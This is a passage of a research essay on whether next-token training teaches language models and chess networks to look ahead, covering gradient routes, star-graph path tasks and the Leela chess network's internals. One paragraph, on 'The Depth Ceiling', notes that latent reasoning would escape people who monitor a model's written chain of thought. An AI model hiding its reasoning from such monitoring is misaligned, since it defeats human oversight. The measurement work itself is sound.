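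The myopia gap is an imperfect measure of learned lookahead. It can be small even when a model looks ahead a lot, because myopic training leaves cases like the accountant example intact, where representing the noun early helps predict the very next token, "an". It can also be large when a model doesn't look ahead at all, because myopic training removes much preparation that involves no future words, such as noting which word came before the current one so that a later position can look it up.

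### Three routes to a feature

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, took the analysis down to single features, by which they mean directions in a model's activations that carry particular pieces of information. They choose one position and one layer and split the whole gradient into three parts:

∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared).

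The direct part passes through the activations at that position to the loss on the next token. In the accountant sentence, it rewards representing "accountant" at "is". The pre-cached part passes through the same activations to the losses on later tokens, so it rewards working out "accountant" as early as "records".

The shared part bypasses those activations. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a circuit that training builds for one position also runs at all the others. If training rewards retrieving the name of a profession at "is", the model may also retrieve it at "records", where training doesn't reward it. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. A representation of a future word may therefore be a side effect of training at other positions.

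Rofin and colleagues tested the three routes on two small tasks in which the first ten tokens are random. In the first task, the remaining tokens repeat the most common token so far. In the second, they repeat the token that most often followed the letter A. Although the random tokens are unpredictable, two-layer models kept track of the relevant information while reading them. When the researchers blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing, that information became much harder to decode, and allowing either one partly reversed this. The second task needed pre-caching, because one layer has to mark which tokens follow an A before the next can count them. Without pre-caching, accuracy on that task fell from at least 99% to 76%.

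The same thing happens in Othello. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves in randomly generated games, and used probes to read the state of each square. Squares that affected the current legal moves were easier to decode than the others, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The direct gradient built only the representations of squares that mattered immediately, while pre-caching and circuit sharing also contributed to those of the other squares, which might matter later in the game. The estimates come from a single training run and vary a lot over the course of a game. They also concern the current state of the board, so they show that the model prepares for later predictions, not that it represents future moves.

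A four-layer model trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53 after normal training and 3.29 after myopic training. This gap was six times GPT-2's, which is surprising because the model was much smaller than GPT-2 and the Pythia results suggest that smaller models have smaller gaps. Part of the reason may be that Wu and colleagues let the loss at later positions train the weights with which attention reads earlier activations, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked most of that training as well. Grammatical features such as parts of speech developed almost equally well under normal and myopic training, mainly by the direct route. Pre-caching mattered more for tracking how far through the story a passage was.

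Rofin and colleagues then turned to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Retraining it would have cost too much, so they removed features one at a time from the finished model and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. For each feature w they calculated

Q(w) = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction),

measuring each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A high Q suggests that pre-caching sustains the feature, and a low Q that direct learning does. Many of the most extreme features in both directions had to do with computer code. A feature for the article "An" was among the ten lowest, with a Q of 0.011, so almost all of its effect was on the next token.

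Rofin and colleagues trained a simple linear map to predict tokens up to several positions ahead from a model's activations, and checked which features it relied on. At every distance, a feature's Q correlated negatively with its contribution to these predictions. Features that mainly served later tokens (high Q) contributed less than features that served the next one. This is evidence against pre-caching as the reason later tokens can be predicted from activations, because in that case high-Q features should be the most useful for predicting them.

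Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about the average token, where much of what a linear map can predict is probably topic and common phrasing. It is weaker evidence about the rare places where planning would help, since a feature that matters once in 2,000 tokens would hardly influence the map. A linear map would also miss a pre-cached feature if it held an intermediate result that later layers still had to process. The map tests only whether later tokens can be decoded, which is the weakest grade of evidence for lookahead.

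Another way to estimate how much looking ahead could improve prediction is to train a model to represent more about later tokens and see whether its next-token loss falls. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with several methods that add a second objective, such as predicting the next few tokens or the model's own later activations. At about 1.5 billion parameters, the models trained with a second objective generally held more decodable information about later tokens, but none predicted the next token of unseen web text better than the ordinary model. Most did slightly worse, and the best version of the paper's own method matched it. This suggests that ordinary training was not missing an easy gain from anticipation, at least at this size. The extra objective did help in Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, where the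 paper's method raised accuracy from 46% to as much as 57%.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also suggests that how far ahead a model computes depends more on what the data require than on how many tokens it is trained to predict at once. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the computation before each output related mainly to the next few tokens, and training on several future tokens at once barely extended that range. On path-finding tasks, the computation related to tokens further ahead, whether the models were trained to predict one token at a time or several.

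### Text that took hours to write

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training on human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Somebody can easily multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but a model has to factorise the product to predict the factors. A model predicting the results section of a scientific paper has to predict what an experiment found, which even the researchers could not have worked out in advance.

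Yudkowsky also points out that people write much of their text over hours or days, while a model has to predict each token in a fixed number of layers. This matters for lookahead because the writer of a proof, a program or a game record has often settled the later parts before writing the earlier ones. Early in a proof, a mathematician may write "choose n so that each error is less than ε/3" because three errors will be added together at the end. A model that anticipated this sum would predict the 3 with more confidence. In the record of a chess game, every move may be the product of several minutes' search by a strong player.

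In a later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader restated the argument in terms of the gradient, which still points towards better prediction when a model has reached a human level of ability. This seems right, and the critics mostly accept it, but they dispute how much we can infer from it about what a model will learn.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky with a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move beforehand. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has not learned to do that, and we can infer very little about the program from the difficulty of perfect play. The available gain can be enormous even when training has almost no chance of discovering how to achieve it.

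Jan Kulveit, also an alignment researcher, added that both people and models have limited computation to allocate. Predicting someone's systematic mistakes may be worth the computation, but predicting their random ones would take a great deal of it for almost no gain. Another commenter, Ward A, observed that the loss counts all tokens equally. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care about the country that comes next, but training gives just as much weight to predicting "capital" after "the". The 3 in the proof likewise counts no more than any of the hundreds of other tokens.

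### Calibrated guesses

Lookahead may reveal the best move, but the most likely human move may be different. Suppose that in recorded games where the knight sacrifice is available, 60% of players find it and the rest play a quiet move. A model that gives the sacrifice a probability of 98%, as a strong player might, has an average loss of 1.58 nats on that move. A model that guesses fifty-fifty does much better, with a loss of 0.69. The best possible prediction, 60% to 40%, has a loss of 0.67, which is only 0.02 nats lower than the fifty-fifty guess.

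Lookahead becomes valuable again if the text reveals how strong the players are. Suppose that half the players are strong and find the sacrifice 95% of the time, and the other half find it 25% of the time. A model that uses the players' ratings to adjust its prediction can bring the average loss down to 0.38. To do so, it has to identify the move a strong player would find, and looking ahead is one way to do that. Text rewards lookahead most when it shows how carefully the writer was thinking.

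In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, titotal argued that a model trained only on human games would learn to play human chess, and that a program built to win, such as Stockfish, would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that text often reports outcomes before the events that led to them. If a game record begins by announcing that White won, predicting White's moves means predicting moves that lead to a win, and a good enough predictor might then play better than the people in its data. This incentive is real but weak. Knowing that White won makes a good move only a little more likely at any one point in a long game, because winners also make mistakes.

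### Steps that writers show and steps they leave out

A writer's deliberation adds to the reward for lookahead only if it isn't written down. When a proof includes all its steps, each one follows from those before it, and a model can predict them one at a time. Christiano made the same distinction: a model may do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or it may be useful because it reproduces the steps that people write down. For example, a model asked about the outcome of a news story could predict the outcome directly or predict a person reasoning about it step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copied reasoning. Christiano expected this to remain an empirical question for some time.

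In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out the missing background and reasoning for mathematical web pages, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the expanded text. It solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 19.4% for a model trained on the pages rewritten as step-by-step explanations and 5.7% for one trained on the original pages.

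Writing the original pages therefore took a good deal of thinking that the small model did not learn to reproduce from the pages alone. Some of the improvement must come from the knowledge of the stronger model that wrote the thoughts, although Ruan and colleagues also got gains when the small model wrote its own. The effect on prediction is less clear. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) notes that Ruan and colleagues saw no fall in loss on mathematical web text, but inserting such thoughts lowered the loss in its own experiments.

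*RLP* (2025) introduced a more direct measure of what deliberation is worth. Before predicting a token of ordinary text, the model writes a short chain of thought, and its reward is

log q(x | text so far, thought) − log q(x | text so far),

where x is the token that actually comes next. This is the available gain on a single token, as defined earlier, with written reasoning in place of lookahead inside the network. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses a simpler rule, rewarding the model if its prediction after reasoning matches the next token. With either reward, the model can write "the next noun is probably accountant" before it predicts the article, and the forward pass that outputs "an" then only has to read the noun.

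## Why can next-token training fail to teach lookahead when the task requires it?

In ordinary text, lookahead may improve predictions so little that training barely encourages it. On some artificial tasks it helps on every example, but standard next-token training can still fail to produce it because training doesn't find how to look ahead.

### A puzzle with one hard step

The best-studied of these tasks is to find a path through a star graph, a central node with several arms of equal length. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced it in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms and random numbers as names for the nodes:

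- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model receives the links between neighbouring nodes, called edges, in a random order rather than arm by arm, such as 2→7, 4→9, 10→6, 4→8, 1→3, 5→10, 8→2, 9→1, 4→5. It then receives the start, 4, and the target, 7, and has to write the path 4, 8, 2, 7.

Only the step from 4 to 8 needs lookahead, because after the model has written 8, there is only one way to go. Three edges leave node 4, leading to 8, 9 and 5, and the model can't tell from those nodes alone which one leads to 7. The easiest method is to work backwards from the target, 7, along the edges 2→7 and 8→2 to node 8, which is next to the start.

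A model that picks one of the three arms at random has a loss of log 3, or about 1.10 nats, on this step, while a model that traces the path has almost no loss. Averaged over the three nodes after the start, tracing the path can lower the loss by about 0.37 nats per token. That is several hundred times the rough estimate of the gain for "a" and "an" in ordinary text.

### What teacher forcing gives away

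Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each later one. To predict 2, it is given 4 and 8 and only has to find the edge that begins with 8. The same lookup leads from 2 to 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model learns the cheat quickly, and after that only the label for 8 can train it to work back from 7 to 8, because it can predict 2 and 7 by lookup alone.

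Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this one label gives an all-or-nothing signal. Suppose the model could perform any of ten operations at each of four steps. Only one of the 10,000 combinations traces the path correctly, and a combination with three right steps and one wrong one does no better than a random guess. With C operations and l steps, there are C^l combinations, and Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the task grows at least as fast as C^l.

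Each label pushes up the score of the correct node, so the gradient on any one example isn't small. But as long as the model's activations carry no information about which arm holds the target, the pushes from different examples favour different arms and cancel out. The sine task of Wu and colleagues, described earlier, was much easier to learn by gradient descent. Each sine the model prepared in advance lowered the error a little by itself, so the model could learn to prepare them one at a time.

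To test their argument, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a Mamba model (a recurrent design without attention) from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. They trained each model on up to 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, about 50% with two arms and 20% with five. When they were given a random neighbour of the start in place of the correct first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

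These models failed on the first prediction, which is a different problem from the accumulation of small errors that critics of next-token prediction often point to. A model with an error rate of 1% per token is good at each single prediction, but it has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in a 200-token answer.

Two changes to the training helped. In the first, the model had to write the path backwards, as 7, 2, 8, 4. Each step is then a simple lookup from the node just written, so the model doesn't need to look ahead. Even models trained from scratch learned the task this way.

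The second change, teacherless training, replaces the correct earlier nodes with placeholders, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph alone. It now has to find 2 by going back one step from 7, and 8 by going back two, whereas before it could get 2 from 8. By Frydenlund's count, this worked in 5 of 15 experiments, and Bachmann and Nagarajan report that in most of the others the models could not even fit the training graphs. Where it did work, the models learned the nodes nearest the target first. This suggests that predicting the later nodes can serve as an easier version of the hard step, and that teacher forcing keeps the model from using them this way.

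### Training on the first step alone

Frydenlund trained models to predict only the first node, which left them no leaked nodes to cheat with. All 44 runs failed, eleven each with two, three, four and five arms, so the leaked nodes are not the whole problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran a similar experiment and accept the result. They claim that cheating lets a model predict all but one of the labels without learning the task, and that the remaining label is not enough to teach it.

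Frydenlund also found that the puzzle's format adds to its difficulty. When the edges of each arm stayed together in order and the question came before the graph, every run succeeded. But in that format a model can find the first node by jumping back a fixed number of positions from the target, so its success does not show that it looks ahead. Shuffled edges are especially hard for a language model because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model needs one rule for an edge that comes before its neighbour in the list and another for one that comes after. Frydenlund proved that a transformer of this kind can still represent the solution, so the model fails because training does not find it.

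*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how much reasoning a model can learn to do without writing it down. This matters because people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought would miss that reasoning. As in Frydenlund's experiment, the only label was the first node. A graph's depth is the number of edges from the start to the target, which is three in the example above. Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, so it never saw an easier case.

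Their small transformer, with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters, perfectly solved depth-three graphs with two to five arms, but not with ten. It failed at depth four regardless of the number of arms. Versions with up to 32 layers, more attention heads or wider activations did no better. The earlier failures were also on graphs of depth four or more.

Large language models got only a little further:

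| Model | Training graphs per configuration | Greatest depth with above-chance results |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | none | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, three examples in the prompt | none | 7 |

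Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with its hidden reasoning switched off and could not fine-tune it, so its limit after training may be higher. Greater scale helped more with breadth than with depth. Qwen 2.5-7B, for example, solved the ten-arm graphs that the small transformer could not, but it also got no further than depth three.

These limits are less regular than the table suggests. At depth five, Qwen 3-32B solved graphs with four and five arms almost perfectly but was at chance with two, three and ten. A model that can solve graphs with five arms should be able to solve those with two, so whether it learns the method seems to depend partly on luck. GPT-4o was also trained on only 100 graphs. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would raise its limit much, since it did not do so for the open models, but they lacked the budget to test this on GPT-4o.

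The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which brought its accuracy to chance level. Its accuracy then either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while the model memorised its training graphs. One would expect an all-or-nothing signal to produce a sudden jump like this.

The best evidence that the bottleneck is discovering the trace, rather than carrying it out, comes from tests at depths the models had not trained on. After training only on depth five, Qwen 3-32B stayed above chance up to depth eight, and GPT-4o got at least as far. But models trained directly on depths six, seven or eight never got above chance.

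When the models failed at greater depths, they often named a node on the correct arm but too far from the start, as though they had traced back from the target and stopped too soon. In the example, this would mean answering 2 instead of 8. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. The small transformer's attention patterns also suggest backward tracing, since its early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes nearer the start. Xu and colleagues did not intervene on these patterns, so the errors are probably the better evidence.

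The small transformer was also capable of more steps. Xu and colleagues first trained it to write out the whole backward trace, then removed the written steps one at a time, so it had to do more and more of the trace internally. It reached depth six with two arms, but still did not get past depth three with three or more. When the large models were allowed to write out the trace, they solved graphs of depth 20 after about 20 training updates.

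*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least three, can in principle look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or 33 steps with eight layers. In the paper's construction, the activations for each node hold a list of the nodes within reach, and each further layer combines these lists to double their range. The construction needs activations wide enough to represent every node, so the figure does not apply directly to a small trained model, but it makes a shortage of layers an unlikely reason for failing at four steps. The paper also proves that gradient descent can learn graph search, but that proof is for a model that writes down each step and learns from a carefully designed curriculum.

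### What easier cases change

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a transformer with only six layers to look much further ahead. Each training example again had a single label, the next node on a path to the goal. The graphs were more varied than star graphs, and the researchers generated them so that every amount of lookahead from one to 20 steps was equally common and simple heuristics did not help. After up to 883 million examples, the model was nearly perfect at all of these distances.

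Saparov and colleagues traced how information moved through the network and found that it had learned the list-merging method that Ma and Sojoudi later analysed. The token for each node stored the set of nodes within reach, and successive layers extended these sets. The network learned this fairly pure form of lookahead from training on correct answers alone.

How far ahead a model learned to look depended heavily on the mix of training cases. On ordinary random graphs, finding the next step usually requires looking only one or two steps ahead, and cases become exponentially rarer as the required lookahead grows. A model trained on such graphs did poorly even at five steps, although its training data included some cases of that length. Easy cases are therefore not enough if hard ones are very rare. A model trained on cases of up to 12 steps also solved cases of 13 and 14 steps, but none longer.

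Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and their own to the curriculum. A model that has learned to trace two steps can trace three by repeating the same operation, and each extension lowers its loss. The curriculum is very likely part of the explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Saparov's network let information flow in both directions between tokens, and it trained on thousands of times more graphs than the small transformer.

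Frydenlund (2025) makes a better-controlled comparison in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Small, ordinary language models with eight layers trained on up to 100 million fresh graphs and still failed on the plain star task, even with only nine nodes. When Frydenlund mixed arms of different lengths into the training data, the models learned the task on small graphs. Having the question name a random node on the correct arm, instead of the one at the end, also worked. For example, if the question asks for the way to 2, the model needs to go back only one step to find 8.

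In both experiments, adding easier cases worked even though the model still saw the correct earlier nodes and could use the cheat. Removing this leak without adding easier cases had not helped. The lack of intermediate steps to learn from therefore seems to be the more basic cause of failure, and the leak does harm mainly by making the later labels useless as practice.

In another experiment, Frydenlund had models list the first node of each arm with its last node before giving the path. The models could write the first nodes in the right order but could not match them with the right last nodes, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the path task. Writing the list did not require choosing an arm, so Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges and has little to do with planning. This distinction matters less for lookahead inside a forward pass, because the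 network has to learn to follow a chain of future steps internally.

All of these remedies work less well on larger graphs. Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the graphs got longer arms or more of them. Saparov and colleagues found that larger graphs were harder to learn and that adding parameters did not solve the problem. Their models struggled on large graphs even when allowed to write out the search.

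### Do search labels avoid these problems?

None of these experiments used targets produced by tree search, but the two causes of failure suggest how such targets should compare with next-token targets. AlphaZero's policy network predicts one move from one position, so its input never includes part of the answer. The same is true in the experiments that label only the first node.

However, teacher forcing on a game record does not leak much either. When a language model predicts the rook's move to h4 in the earlier puzzle, its input includes the sacrifice and the capture, but these only determine the current position, which a policy network would also receive. The model still has to find the mate. The leak is so harmful in a star graph because the arms never branch, so the previous node determines the next one. In chess, nearly every position allows a choice of moves, and finding a later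 move in a winning line is an easier case of the same problem. Human game records and search labels both provide these easier cases, although search is more likely to label them correctly.

The training signal should also be less all-or-nothing in chess. Self-play supplies shorter versions of a long tactic, and many positions contain partial clues. For example, a check or an exposed king makes a sacrifice more likely to work. A network can therefore lower its loss gradually, whereas the star graph has no such clues by design. However, a network can also use these clues instead of looking ahead.

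Search labels still supervise only the answer, so a deep mate might be as hard to discover as the path in a graph of depth six if the training games contained no shorter versions of it. Long forced lines are also presumably rare in ordinary games, as deep searches are in the random graphs of Saparov and colleagues, and this could make them harder to learn. Self-play provides the shorter lines that lead up to them but does not make the long ones common.

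### Labels from further ahead

Another remedy is to train the model on more of the future than the next token, as teacherless training does. Frydenlund tried another version, in which the model must rank all the remaining path nodes above the nodes of other arms at every step, with the nearest first. This made the star task learnable on small graphs and did better than treating the remaining nodes as an unordered set. At each step the model has to work out nodes that are several edges away, which it can't do with a single lookup.

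*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changed the training data and left the objective almost unchanged. In half of the training examples, a later part of the path was inserted between special markers before the first step. The path 4, 8, 2, 7 might become 4, [2], 8, 2, 7. To predict the 2 in brackets, a model has to trace only one step back from the target, 7, so the insertion probably provides another source of easier cases.

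Their main model was Llama 3.2-1B. With ordinary training, it performed at chance on graphs of depth four, scoring 50% with two arms, 20% with five and 5% with twenty. After training with insertions, it scored 100% on all three, even when it gave the path without writing an insertion first. On two-armed graphs of depth nine, direct answers stayed near chance, but accuracy rose to 91% when the model first wrote its own intermediate goal, which is a few tokens of written reasoning.

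A model with 3 billion parameters solved the depth-nine graphs directly after the same training, though these graphs had only two arms. GPT-4o, a much more capable model, reached only depth five after fine-tuning on the first node. The larger Llama model also learned the depth-four graphs with two and five arms from ordinary next-token training, so the Clever Hans cheat does not always prevent a pretrained model from finding the solution.

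In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to compute several steps ahead before it outputs a token. Their method, latent lookahead, feeds the model's final activations back in as extra input a set number of times. Training compares the result at each extra position with the corresponding future token, and the extra positions can influence one another in both directions.

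In one of their Sudoku examples, the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row can only hold 3, so the first has to be 1. A model that writes the cells from left to right has to work out the later cell before it can be sure of the first. They compared their method with ordinary training and with "pause" tokens, which give the model the same number of extra positions but do not train them to predict the future:

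| Task | Next-token training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (reachability in graphs) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Adding layers was a poor substitute for latent lookahead. An ordinary transformer solved 78% of the small Sudokus with two layers and 80% with 32. Noci and colleagues also tried standard multi-token prediction, which adds outputs that predict the next several tokens during training and are not used afterwards. On Sudoku, its benefit levelled off as the number of predicted tokens grew, while the benefit of latent lookahead kept rising. But latent lookahead runs the network many times before making a decision, so the improvement does not show that a single forward pass learned to look further ahead. When Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead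 to pretrained language models, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed and on the whole no better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories suffer from the same problem. A novel may open with a conflict, then give the backstory that later resolves it, so the writer has to work out the backstory first. A model that sees the conflict and the backstory can learn to write a passable resolution without learning to plan one. They did not test this, and Frydenlund doubts that a difficulty with shuffled edges will carry over to natural language, where words have meanings that help connect them.

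Thankaraj and colleagues tested their insertions on short children's stories, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the model received an explicit goal for a later sentence, GPT-4 preferred its stories to those of an ordinary model prompted with examples 77% of the time. When both models simply continued the story, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with insertions only 40% of the time. Training on future sentences made the model better at reaching a goal someone else supplied, but there was no sign that it planned better by itself.

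## What lookahead has been found in chess networks, and does it depend on the labels?

In chess, the direct evidence of lookahead inside a network comes mainly from Leela, whose policy network learned from the results of tree search. Other networks of similar design have learned from engine scores, future positions or human moves. If they looked ahead less than Leela, the labels would be a likely cause. But most studies of those networks have measured something other than internal lookahead, so any comparison is indirect.

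### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues filtered their puzzles using Leela, which has 109 million parameters, and a weaker network with 390,000. They dropped a puzzle if the weaker network gave more than a 10% probability to any move the solver had to find, or if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%. That left about 22,500 puzzles.

To make the altered boards for activation patching, a program added or removed a pawn or moved another piece. It kept the change only if it made Leela stop choosing the winning move but barely changed the tiny network's output. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the altered square was h6. The researchers patched one square at one layer at a time and measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

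In the early layers, the altered square matters most, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the square where the present move lands matters most, because Leela's output stage computes the move's score partly from that square. In between, the landing square of the third ply (h4 in this puzzle) becomes important. At layer 10, patching that square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would cut 50% to about 37%.

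One of Leela's 360 attention heads, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger effect than any other. It often carries information from the third ply's landing square to the first ply's, here from h4 to g6. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting just the weight that links those two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and it had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

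Dozens of other heads attend along the lines on which a knight, bishop or rook can move. In puzzles with solutions longer than three plies, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information flowing from the third ply's landing square through the heads for the piece that lands there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The effect therefore depends on which piece will land on the square, which is hard to explain if the activations at h4 record only that the square is free and unguarded.

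They also trained a probe to predict the third ply's landing square, given the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. These conditions were about as favourable as possible, since Leela solves every puzzle in the set and the opponent's reply is nearly always obvious.

Together, the patching and probe results are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it. But the evidence is strongest for positions where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This happens in 83% of the filtered puzzles and 47% of the unfiltered ones. When the reply lands elsewhere, nearly all the effects are weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 matters less than the rest of the head.

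### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which of their moves land on the same square, then repeated the tests on longer solutions. Patching the landing square of the fifth ply affected Leela's choice of first move in most groups of puzzles, but hardly at all in some. A probe for the seventh ply did only a little better than one on a random network, so Cruz puts the limit of Leela's lookahead near that ply.

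L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth ply. It responds when a piece moves to a square, the opponent captures it there, and the next move goes to a different square. This pattern can begin at the first or third ply, which suggests that Leela has learned an operation it can reuse at different distances rather than a separate rule for each depth.

The mechanism is otherwise rather specialised. Head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and head L12H17 matters more when it does not. In three-ply puzzles where every move lands on a different square, patching any single head had little effect. Cruz says the tests cannot settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

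Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which Leela gave about equal probability. Patching the third ply of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines at once. The result does suggest that Leela represents both lines, but it is weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because move probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one favoured move will usually raise the other's. L12H12 also seemed to handle the two lines independently. Leela may therefore follow two lines in parallel and choose between their scores at the output stage.

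### A test on composed problems

The forum post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024) reports a different kind of test, later run by the reader who had argued for "multi-move patterns" in the comments on Jenner's post. The test used chess problems composed as puzzles, which look unlike ordinary games. Of 193,704 problems from a German problem society's website, 1,895 had normal rules, a verified solution and only one winning move.

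Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the mates. p.b. reasoned that if it did so by following the line to mate, longer mates should be harder, and its estimate of White's winning chances should jump when it finds the solution. But Leela solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones, and its estimate didn't jump. The estimate was about 40% in the mates it solved and 30% in those it missed, regardless of length. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to nearly zero even though Leela had picked the winning move.

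Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard, so Leela often found the first move because it looked natural, without seeing why it won. The filter with the tiny network was meant to exclude such cases. p.b. had considered a similar filter but thought people would complain that it picked only puzzles that networks are bad at.

The two results are compatible. Composed problems often begin with a surprising quiet move, whereas the evidence from Leela's activations covers forcing lines, most of which involve a sacrifice. A mechanism specialised for those lines would be little help in finding a mate in two that starts with a quiet move. So the post is good evidence against a general search inside Leela, but only weak evidence against the narrower lookahead that Jenner and Cruz describe. Jenner also finds it quite plausible that lookahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength,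 and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether the lookahead decides what Leela plays. They used a technique called the logit lens to read a move choice from every layer, switching off the later layers' contributions and passing the result through the normal output stage. The strength of these choices rises slowly through the middle of the network, to an Elo rating of 1,117 after layer 11, and then faster, to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the output. The faster rise starts in the layer that contains L12H12, as one would expect if lookahead contributes to it, but the late layers also do many other things.

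In many puzzles, a middle layer favored the right move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and found 8,648 that passed filters like Jenner's. They required Leela to give each later move of the solution more than 50% probability after the earlier moves had been played, so Leela could play the rest of the line.

When they repeated the Leela tests on these puzzles, they still found lookahead. The third ply's landing square again had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, and the attention head L12H12 again carried information back from it. A probe decoded the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last round of attention, so the final per-square sub-network must have lowered its rank.

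A sacrifice occurred in 87% of the solutions, and in 68% of the puzzles Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play. They used formulas from an old version of Stockfish to score each layer's choices on features such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that later layers increasingly favoured safer moves.

To test whether this preference was the cause, they added a fixed vector to the activations that made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. They derived the vector from ordinary positions rather than puzzles. Adding it at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had failed without the vector, and failed 129 that it had solved. Random vectors had much smaller effects, so the preference for safety is probably a main cause, even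 if the Stockfish formulas only approximate whatever Leela represents.

These mistakes did not come from the labels. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its trials went to the right move. With each move's share of the trials as the training target, the second-to-last layer would have had a lower loss than the final output in 77.5% of the puzzles. But a target can correct a network only on positions that occur in training, and Sandmann and colleagues think the puzzle positions most likely never did.

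Even if some similar positions did occur, they may have been too rare to matter. Suppose that a preference for safe moves lowers the loss by 0.05 nats in ordinary positions and raises it by 2.5 nats where a sacrifice is the only winning move. Training will favour the preference as long as fewer than about one position in fifty requires such a sacrifice. Applying the preference only when lookahead finds no winning sacrifice would lower the loss further, but by an average of only 0.0025 nats if such sacrifices occur once in a thousand positions.

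Training on the same search results thus led Leela both to look ahead and to override the moves it finds that way. This makes playing strength a poor measure of lookahead, because a network can solve a puzzle internally and still play the wrong move.

### Engine moves, engine scores and future positions

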